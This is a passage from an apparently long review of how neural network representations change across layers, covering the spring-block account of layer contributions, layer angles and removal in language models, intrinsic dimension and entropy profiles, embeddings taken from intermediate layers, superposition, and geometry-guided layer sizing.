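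*Residual Alignment* (2024) comes closer to measuring speed. In a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the successive representations of an image were equally spaced along a line. This matches the constant speed that the energy argument predicts for a ResNet without a leak. The class averages also grew with depth, so relative measures would make these equal steps look smaller towards the output.

### Springs, friction and noise

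Many networks do not separate classes evenly across layers. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (Shi, Pan and Dokmanić, 2024) reports that the balance between layers depends on nonlinearity and noise. Shi and colleagues trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits. They varied the nonlinearity by changing the factor by which each unit multiplies negative numbers, from 1 (a linear network) to 0 (ReLU). They added noise by corrupting the data, raising the learning rate, using smaller batches or switching off random units during training (dropout).

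With strong nonlinearity and little noise, the later layers did most of the separation. Adding noise spread the separation more evenly across the layers, and adding still more shifted it to the early layers.

Shi and colleagues reproduce this behaviour with a chain of blocks joined by springs. A wall holds one end of the chain, and a force pulls the other end towards a target. The length of each spring represents how much one layer lowers the logarithm of the ratio of within-class to between-class variance. Friction under the blocks represents nonlinearity, and random shaking represents noise.

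Without noise, a block stops moving once the difference between the pulls of its two springs is no greater than the friction. If the springs have stiffness k and the friction is μ, each spring ends up longer than the one before it by

μ/k.

With eight springs, a total length of 8, a stiffness of 1 and a friction of 0.1, the spring lengths rise steadily from 0.65 at the wall to 1.35 at the far end. The last layer therefore does about twice as much as the first.

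Shaking helps the blocks overcome friction. When it is strong, the difference in length between neighbouring springs becomes (μ_R − μ_L)/2k, where μ_R is the friction against moving towards the target and μ_L the friction against moving back. If μ_R is 0.1 and μ_L is 0.2, the lengths now fall from 1.175 to 0.825. The early layers do more only if μ_L is larger than μ_R. Shi and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that noise builds up as activations pass through the network, so the last layers have the noisiest gradients. The model is an analogy, and they do not derive it from a network's equations.

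Test accuracy was generally highest when the layers shared the work evenly, though the differences could be small. In one comparison, a learning rate of 0.001 gave the most even split and the highest accuracy, 92.5%, compared with 91.9% at 0.0001 and 90.0% at 0.01. On CIFAR-10, when the noise came from the learning rate, the later layers did slightly more of the work in the best networks.

In the spring model, the difference between neighbouring springs is the same along the whole chain. The layers' contributions can therefore rise, fall or stay level, but the middle can't contribute less than both ends. Real networks are less regular. One 20-layer network had a slow stretch near the output, where layers 14 to 18 made no progress or even undid some. Shi and colleagues cut the network after layer 13 and trained a new output layer, which gave a test accuracy of 89.6%. Retraining all the remaining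 layers raised it to 90.1%.

### Small turns in language models

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that the middle layers change representations less than the first and last layers do. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, they measured the angle between each token's vector before and after every layer. In Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned the vectors by close to 90 degrees, while most of the layers between them turned the vectors by around 26 degrees.

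The representations of about 0.4% of tokens hardly changed direction in the middle layers. The ones Liu and colleagues checked belonged to the first tokens of documents. Massive activations probably explain this, since adding a vector of ordinary length to a very long one barely changes its direction.

Across Pythia models of different depths, the first and last layers turned the vectors by similar angles, but the average turn per middle layer shrank roughly in inverse proportion to depth. According to the energy argument, extra layers should likewise divide the slow change in the middle into smaller steps.

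However, Cheng and colleagues found that the estimated dimension of last-token vectors peaks well inside Pythia-6.9B. The two papers used different sets of points, but together they suggest that the middle layers of these models are slow and high-dimensional. If so, Jacot and Kaiser's formula, in which speed grows with excess dimension, would not explain why these layers are slow.

Liu and colleagues found large angles between the updates of neighbouring layers, whereas on a smooth path these updates should be nearly parallel. They suggest that many middle layers make similar but noisy corrections, whose errors partly cancel when added together. This averaging would make the depth-related part of the loss fall roughly in inverse proportion to depth. In about 200 data points from the Chinchilla language models, this part of the loss fell as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3.

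Small residual networks trained to imitate a deeper one gave further support. When the deeper network followed a smooth path, the loss eventually fell in inverse proportion to the cube of depth. When its layers were unrelated, the loss fell in inverse proportion to depth, as in the language models.

The large angles are consistent with Gahtan and colleagues' finding that updates resemble one another, because CKA ignores rotation. If one layer records a text's topic along one direction and the next records it along a perpendicular one, the updates are 90 degrees apart but their CKA is 1.

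*Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, CKA places layers 0 to 2 and layers 19 to 27 in one group, separate from the layers between them. This would fit a representation that moves away from its early form and later returns to it. But massive activations that exist only in the middle layers could produce the same grouping if the comparison includes the first token.

### Nearly linear steps

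In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024), Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues fitted the best linear map from each layer's vectors to the next layer's. They scored the fit as 1 minus its squared error, measured as a share of the total, and the score was close to 0.99 in models including GPT-2, Llama and OPT.

Small updates can produce such a score whatever the layer computes. If an update is a tenth as long as the vector it is added to, and no linear map can predict any of it, the squared error is only about 1% of the total, so the score is about 0.99. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the previous layer's vectors and scored only the updates, the scores fell considerably.

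Razzhigaev and colleagues also trained small models with a penalty on the angle between successive layers. The layers became more alike, as intended, but also less linear. In a model with 650 million parameters, the average score on a set of language tests rose from 43.3 to 46.1. They suggest that the model compensates for smaller steps with more nonlinear processing. A layer that changes the representation only a little can therefore still perform a complex computation.

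### Even progress in prediction

*A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (He and Su, 2024) gives a rival account of language models. At each layer, He and Su used linear regression to predict the next token and measured the share of variance left unexplained. Each layer, including the middle ones, lowered this share by about the same factor in models including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers, showed the same pattern, but T5 did not.

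This is weaker evidence than the earlier law for classifiers. The regression predicts the token's index in the vocabulary, so an answer of 5,000 counts as nearly right when the correct index is 5,001, even if the two tokens have nothing in common. The effect can also be small. In GPT-1, the factor was 0.993, so the unexplained share fell by only about 7% over 12 layers. Over such a small range, a line that is straight on a logarithmic scale is almost straight on an ordinary scale too.

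A more direct method, the logit lens, applies the model's output matrix to the vectors at each layer to produce a prediction. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that these predictions improve little in the first half of the network and approach the final prediction in the second. Progress therefore seems uneven across layers, although the output matrix may be unable to decode the earlier vectors.

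### Removing and swapping layers

Removing a single layer does little harm to many networks with skip connections. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that removing a layer from a transformer did serious harm only when it was the first layer. It also cites earlier work by Andreas Veit and colleagues, who found that ResNets tolerate the removal of a layer but convolutional networks without skip connections do not, which suggests that the tolerance depends on skip connections.

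Lad and colleagues removed layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. The exceptions were changing the first layer and, in Pythia, swapping the last two, both of which were catastrophic. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than removing one, so these layers contribute something even though their exact order matters little.

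Csordás and colleagues found that the layers making small updates come later in the network. In Llama 3.1 70B, the length of each layer's update relative to the vector it modifies was steady through the first half, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the model's computations for later tokens. But these layers mattered as much as earlier ones for predicting the current token, so whether they look redundant depends on which output is measured. Most of these results come from ten school mathematics problems.

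Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict every layer of Qwen2.5-14B from every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the deeper model spread the same computation over more layers. If the energy argument is right, extra layers should instead lengthen the middle and leave the ends unchanged, so the third layer of the 28-layer model should match the third layer of the 48-layer model, not the fifth. But this comparison could easily miss the fast stretches if they are only a layer or two long.

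Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, measured the depth at which layers' updates switch from cancelling parts of the existing vector to reinforcing them. In Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the switch came between 56% and 75% of the way through the model in 35 of 36 tests. It did not come consistently later in larger models, on harder problems or in models trained to reason at length. Hu and colleagues caution that some of their other measures are unstable. One placed the switch at layer 20 of a model on one task and at layer 1 on another.

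Removing similar layers can still hurt a model. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared two ways of choosing layers to delete from Qwen3-8B. Deleting the layer selected by CKA raised perplexity by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer selected by a swapping test. With three layers deleted, the increases were 24.3% and 10.2%. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) reports that in Llama and Qwen models, which layers look redundant can depend on the objective used to select them.

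### Attempts to use more of the depth

Csordás and colleagues compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, a design that reuses the same layers several times. They trained two versions of each on mathematics problems, one to predict both the question and the answer and the other to predict only the answer. Both designs used more of their depth when trained to predict only the answer. On problems longer than those in training, answer-only training raised accuracy from 41% to 48% in the standard transformer and from 36% to 63% in MoEUT.

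Work from 2026 changes the network more directly. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) argues that a deep layer can compute something useful even when its output mostly repeats its input. Its method, ReFlux, passes on only the newly computed change instead of the full vector. *CascadeFormer* (2026) starts from the view that later layers do less. It attributes this to how the network's structure distributes gradients over depth, and tapers the network to save computation.

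Gahtan and colleagues weakened the skip connections in a 12-layer language model, a change that resembles adding a leak. Mild weakening left the layers as similar as before, and any weakening strong enough to make them much more distinct also disrupted training. This makes it harder to test Jacot and Kaiser's leaky networks as models of transformers.

### Telling slow layers from redundant ones

A layer can change the representation only slightly and still be necessary. If 30 layers each turn a vector by 3 degrees in the same direction, together they turn it by 90 degrees. Removing any one layer loses only 3 of those degrees, so each would look dispensable if the layers were removed one at a time, even though removing all 30 would lose the whole turn.

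A better test is to remove longer and longer runs of middle layers, briefly retrain the network and compare it with the original. If the middle layers only copy their input, as in Jacot's construction, the network should perform as well as the original no matter how many are removed. If they average out errors, the loss should rise gradually as more are removed. If they carry out successive steps of a computation, retraining should fail to restore performance once too few layers are left for those steps.

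A test of whether layers are redundant has to include tasks that need several steps, because layers that are close to redundant for questions of knowledge can be necessary for mathematics. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Andrey Gromov and colleagues, who removed half the layers of a language model. This had little effect on the model's score on a broad test of knowledge, but its performance on mathematics fell.

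## Are the low-dimensional layers where the useful features are?

A feature is a property of the input, such as an animal's shape or a sentence's topic, that later layers can extract from a representation. Researchers who find different dimension profiles also draw different conclusions about which layers contain the useful features.

On the bottleneck view, weight decay removes the dimensions the task doesn't depend on, including any that the task's symmetries make irrelevant. Jacot's network, for example, discarded information about rotation and kept two numbers. The low-dimensional layers should therefore hold the features that matter for the training task.

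The peak view places abstract features at high dimension, in the layers where a language model first works out the grammar and meaning of a sequence. The valley view again places useful features at low dimension, this time because compression discards detail and leaves a summary that suits many tasks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the valley view to explain why tasks that compare whole texts work best with representations from intermediate layers, while text generation benefits from the full depth.

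### Grammar and meaning at the dimension peak

Cheng and colleagues trained small probe networks on the last token's vector at every layer. In two tasks, the probes predicted a sentence's length and which words it contains, which are surface properties. In three others, they predicted whether the sentence is grammatical, whether it makes sense, and whether it puts two events in a plausible order.

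On the three abstract tasks, accuracy generally reached or came close to its maximum within the dimension peak. Information about sentence length began to drop sharply at or just before the start of the peak. Information about individual words fell in the early layers and partly returned after the peak, probably because the model has to produce a specific word at the end.

The accuracy of linear classifiers on two practical tasks, judging film reviews and detecting toxic comments, also levelled off within the peak. In OPT, the peak came later than in the other models, and accuracy on the abstract tasks levelled off later too. This makes a coincidence less likely, although OPT is only one model.

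However, accuracy stayed high after the dimension fell. This information therefore becomes easy to read at the peak, and later layers retain it in fewer dimensions. The results don't show that the model needs the extra dimensions, even at the peak. Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that remove layers or restrict their dimension.

A probe may also do better on a higher-dimensional cloud because it has more directions to work with. Brain research gives a reason for caution. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and found that middle layers usually predict brain activity best. But when Yi-Chien Lin and colleagues, in one of those studies, compared trained models with untrained ones that had equally long vectors, the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Probing untrained models in the same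 way would show how much of the accuracy at the dimension peak comes from training.

### Which layer gives the best embeddings

An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, which lets a computer search, sort or compare texts by their vectors. Skean and colleagues took embeddings from every layer of several language models and scored them on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark, including classifying texts, grouping them and reordering search results. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer scored higher than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

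Comparing one layer with the best of dozens slightly favours the dozens, but chance is unlikely to produce a gap of 16%. The harder question is whether compression causes the improvement, and several of Skean and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't:

- BERT and Mamba also do best at intermediate layers, although neither has a deep entropy valley.
- In Pythia-410M, entropy is related to task scores, but the measure of association runs from 0 to 1 and has no sign. It cannot show whether low entropy helps or hurts.
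- Two versions of Llama 3 8B adapted for embeddings both became less sensitive to small changes in a text. Entropy rose in one and fell in the other.

Images provide better support for the valley view. AIM, the image transformer with an entropy valley, classifies images best from its middle layers. In four other vision transformers, which do not predict patches in order, accuracy kept improving up to the last layers. But AIM's last layers may do worse because they specialise in predicting the next patch, whether or not the middle layers compress anything. The same explanation would apply to language models, whose last layers have to predict the next token.

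Skean and colleagues' theory also associates good embeddings with high entropy across different texts. The valley is in the entropy among the tokens of a single text, and that entropy can be low even when different texts are far apart.

### Wording and meaning near the entropy minimum

Rizwan and colleagues used a stricter test of meaning. Each item has an original sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that shares many of the original's words but means something else. For "the dog chased the cat", a paraphrase might be "the cat fled from the dog" and a distractor "the cat chased the dog". A layer passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

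The items came from CounterFact, which mostly changes the names in factual statements, and SugarCrepe++, which changes the objects, attributes or relations in descriptions. Rizwan and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without instruction tuning, and two models trained to produce embeddings.

Shared wording misled the models most at about 40% to 60% of their depth, where entropy is at its lowest or just starting to recover. They separated meanings cleanly only in later layers. On the embedding benchmark, scores for classification, search and text similarity also dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. The best layers were usually among the last few, though not always the last. Scores for grouping generally improved with depth, while scores for reordering search results hardly changed.

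This conflicts with Skean and colleagues' finding that the best layer is often near the middle. Both groups find that the last layer is not always best, but they tested different models, and Skean and colleagues' main comparison averages over all tasks. Middle layers therefore do not have an advantage in every language model, and the layers with the lowest entropy are not reliably the best for representing meaning.

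The long vector on the first token may explain part of the dip. Rizwan and colleagues made one kind of embedding by averaging all the token vectors and rescaling the result to length 1. If the first token's vector is far longer than the rest, every text's average points in almost the same direction. The small differences that remain depend on the sum of the other vectors, which tends to grow with the number of tokens. A paraphrase with two extra words could then be further from the original than a distractor with the same number of tokens as the original.

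Embeddings made from the last token alone typically levelled off or improved slowly in the middle layers instead of dipping, as one would expect if the first token caused the dip. But KaLM's embeddings also weakened in the middle layers, even though KaLM has no entropy dip, so the first token is probably not the whole cause. Repeating the test without the first token would separate its effect from other causes.

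Sensitivity to wording persists beyond the middle layers. The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact but did poorly on SugarCrepe++ when only an attribute or a relation changed. This sensitivity also affects practical tools such as BERTScore, which scores summaries by comparing token vectors. In 64% of cases, it scored a wrong summary with similar wording at least as high as the correct one. When Rizwan and colleagues edited a fact stored in a model, the model's top answer changed for 57% of unrelated prompts with similar wording, compared with 49% of those with different wording.

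### What classifiers lose on the way to the output

The drawback of low dimension is clearer in image classifiers. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then fitted linear probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had never seen. In most of the experiments, the probes were most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel, the run of later layers that compress the representation. Within the tunnel, accuracy on the new classes fell along with the rank. In ResNet-34, the rank jumps at layer 29, and so does accuracy on new datasets.

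The loss was smallest on STL-10, a dataset that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. As the bottleneck view predicts, the tunnel seems to keep what separates the training classes and discard much of the rest, which can include features useful for other tasks.

A second experiment measured how much information the tunnel removes. A VGG-19 network learned to classify five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five, and its accuracy on the first five fell from 92.0% to 50.8%. Masarczyk and colleagues then retrained only a linear classifier on the original images. It reached 74.4% when attached just before the tunnel but only 56.1% when attached after a tunnel, even though that tunnel came from the network's training on the first five classes. Much of the information about the first task was therefore still present in the early layers.

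Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested how general this harm is. They trained 64 networks under different conditions and fitted 8,604 linear probes. For each new dataset, they divided the accuracy at the last hidden layer by the accuracy at the best layer. If the best layer scores 50% and the last hidden layer 40%, the network retains 80% of its best accuracy.

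| Performance retained on new datasets | Strength of tunnel | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | strong | 39 |
| 80% to 90% | medium | 13 |
| 90% to 95% | weak | 8 |
| 95% or more | negligible | 4 |

The training data made a large difference. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average share retained from 64% to 78%. In one network design, the decline began at layer 9 with images 32 pixels wide and at layer 13 with images 224 pixels wide. Training on more classes had the largest effect on the share retained. Among widely used networks trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, Harun and colleagues found a tunnel only in ResNet-50.

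This fits the bottleneck view, because a task with more classes and more varied images depends on more variables, so the network can discard less. But a falling dimension doesn't necessarily harm transfer. Ansuini and colleagues found that estimated dimension falls towards the output in many ImageNet classifiers, and Harun and colleagues found that most of the ImageNet networks they tested lose little performance on new datasets. Confirming that both can happen together would require measuring dimension and transfer in the same networks.

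### Few dimensions can hold many features

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. For example, five features can fit in a plane if their directions are 72 degrees apart. When only one is active, with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. A threshold of 0.5 therefore identifies the active feature.

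Superposition works best when few features are active at once. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.03. If 20 such features are active with strength 1, together they change the measured value of any other feature by about 0.14, so an active feature is still easy to detect. Many thousands of features could share the space this way. The solution Súkeník and colleagues described, in which ten classes share five directions, is a smaller case of the same arrangement.

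A dimension count therefore does not give the number of features. The bottleneck theory's prediction is most likely to hold for tasks like the falling ball, where position and velocity vary continuously and the network needs all of them at once. It is less informative about language, where any one sentence involves only a few of the features a model can represent.

Measures based on variance have another blind spot. Suppose a layer records a sentence's topic along one direction and whether the sentence is negated along another:

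| Direction | Values | Share of variance | Accuracy of a probe for negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | +10 or −10 | 99.99% | 50% |
| Negation | +0.1 or −0.1 | 0.01% | 100% |

If the two vary independently, this cloud has an entropy of 0.001 nats, or about 1.001 effective directions. PCA would count only one direction, even with a threshold of 99%. Yet the small direction distinguishes true statements from false ones. The next layer can amplify it with a single large weight, as long as any noise along it is much smaller than 0.1.

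The same effect could explain why Valeriani and colleagues linked meaning to the layers after the peak, while Cheng and colleagues linked it to the peak itself. Valeriani and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which succeeds only when meaning accounts for much of the distance between points. Cheng and colleagues used a trained probe, which can detect meaning even when it accounts for little of that distance. Meaning could therefore become readable at the peak and dominate distances only later, as other variation disappears. Part of the disagreement may also come from how the points were made, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and Cheng and colleagues used the last token. Running both classifiers on both sets of points would show which difference matters.

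### Setting the size of each layer from its geometry

In 2026, two groups used geometric measurements to decide how much capacity to give each layer of a language model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, worked with models in which most layers have hundreds of smaller networks, called experts, in place of one small network. Each token goes to only a few experts.

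Each expert receives ℓ numbers and passes them through m intermediate units, so its Jacobian rank is at most the smaller of ℓ and m. An expert with ℓ = m = 512 has the same number of weights as one with ℓ = 256 and m = 1,024, but its rank can be twice as high. In tests at two model sizes, the loss was lowest when ℓ and m were roughly equal.

Wang and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer's inputs with TwoNN. The estimate rose through the shallow layers, peaked in the middle or later, and declined near the output. They gave the deeper layers larger experts but fewer of them, which kept the size and computation of every layer nearly constant.

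| Arrangement | Loss, 3.4 billion parameters | Loss, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller experts in every layer | 2.2391 | 2.1041 |
| Larger experts in every layer | 2.2305 | 2.1038 |
| Larger experts in deeper layers only | 2.2234 | 2.0956 |
| Larger experts in shallow layers only | 2.2422 | 2.1092 |

The gain over the better uniform model is 0.007 to 0.008, several times the standard deviation between repeated runs of a baseline model (0.0012 at the smaller size and 0.0015 at the larger). On nine question-answering tests, the average score was 0.6 points above the best uniform model's at the smaller size and 0.9 points above at the larger.

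The reversed arrangement did worse than either uniform model, so the order of the layers matters. But the measured dimensions only divided the model into shallow and deep parts. Any other rule that favoured the deeper layers would have led to a similar design, so the experiment does not show that dimension explains the gain.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Layerwise FFN Width Allocation in Transformers*, used a different measurement and favoured the early layers. They measured how much the small network in each layer changes the shape of the cloud of tokens, and gave wider networks to the layers with more change. If all layers have the same intrinsic dimension d, their rule makes a layer's width proportional to

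(measured change)^(d/(d + 3)).

With d = 3, the exponent is one half, so a layer with four times as much change gets twice the width. When the token vectors were rescaled to equal length before measuring, most of the change occurred in the early layers.

In models with 440 million parameters, the best of these designs had an average loss of 3.430 over five runs, compared with 3.449 for uniform width and 3.446 for a smooth taper designed by hand. Losses varied by about 0.02 between runs, but each set of runs shared its starting weights and order of data, which makes the comparison more precise. Mudarisov and colleagues do not claim a statistically clear difference.

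The two designs are compatible, because Wang and colleagues changed the size of individual experts while keeping each layer's total fixed, whereas Mudarisov and colleagues changed the totals. But Wu and colleagues also improved on a uniform transformer by making it narrowest three quarters of the way through. Several quite different arrangements can lower the loss, so a lower loss is weak evidence that the measurement used to guide a design identifies the layers with the most useful features.

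### Restricting dimension to test the three views

People trying to interpret a network can best use a dimension profile to decide which layers to examine. A sharp rise or fall in dimension marks layers where the representation changes in kind, and comparing probes from before and after the change can show what appeared or disappeared. The profile cannot show what the features are or how many there are.

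Probes show what information a layer makes available, but the network may not use it. Testing whether it does requires an intervention. In the negation example, we could move a point from +0.1 to −0.1 along the small direction and check whether the output changes accordingly. If it does, the network uses that direction, even though it carries little variance.

Restricting the dimension of a layer's representations could decide between the three views. An experiment could take a trained language model and project the vectors of ordinary tokens at one layer onto k directions fitted on many prompts. Brief retraining would let the other layers adapt to the projected vectors, which could otherwise hurt performance just by being unfamiliar. Repeating this for different layers and values of k would show how many dimensions each layer needs for predicting text, for grammar and meaning, and for tasks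 outside the model's training.

If the bottleneck view is right, restricting the middle layers to a small k should hurt prediction only slightly, though it may hurt performance on unrelated tasks. If the peak view is right, restricting the layers at the peak should do the most damage to grammar and meaning in every later layer. If compression produces good embeddings, moderately restricting the middle layers should maintain or improve their quality.

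The experiment should also compare the k directions with the most variance against k directions trained to preserve the model's predictions. If the trained directions work much better at the same k, the network depends on features that entropy and PCA largely miss.
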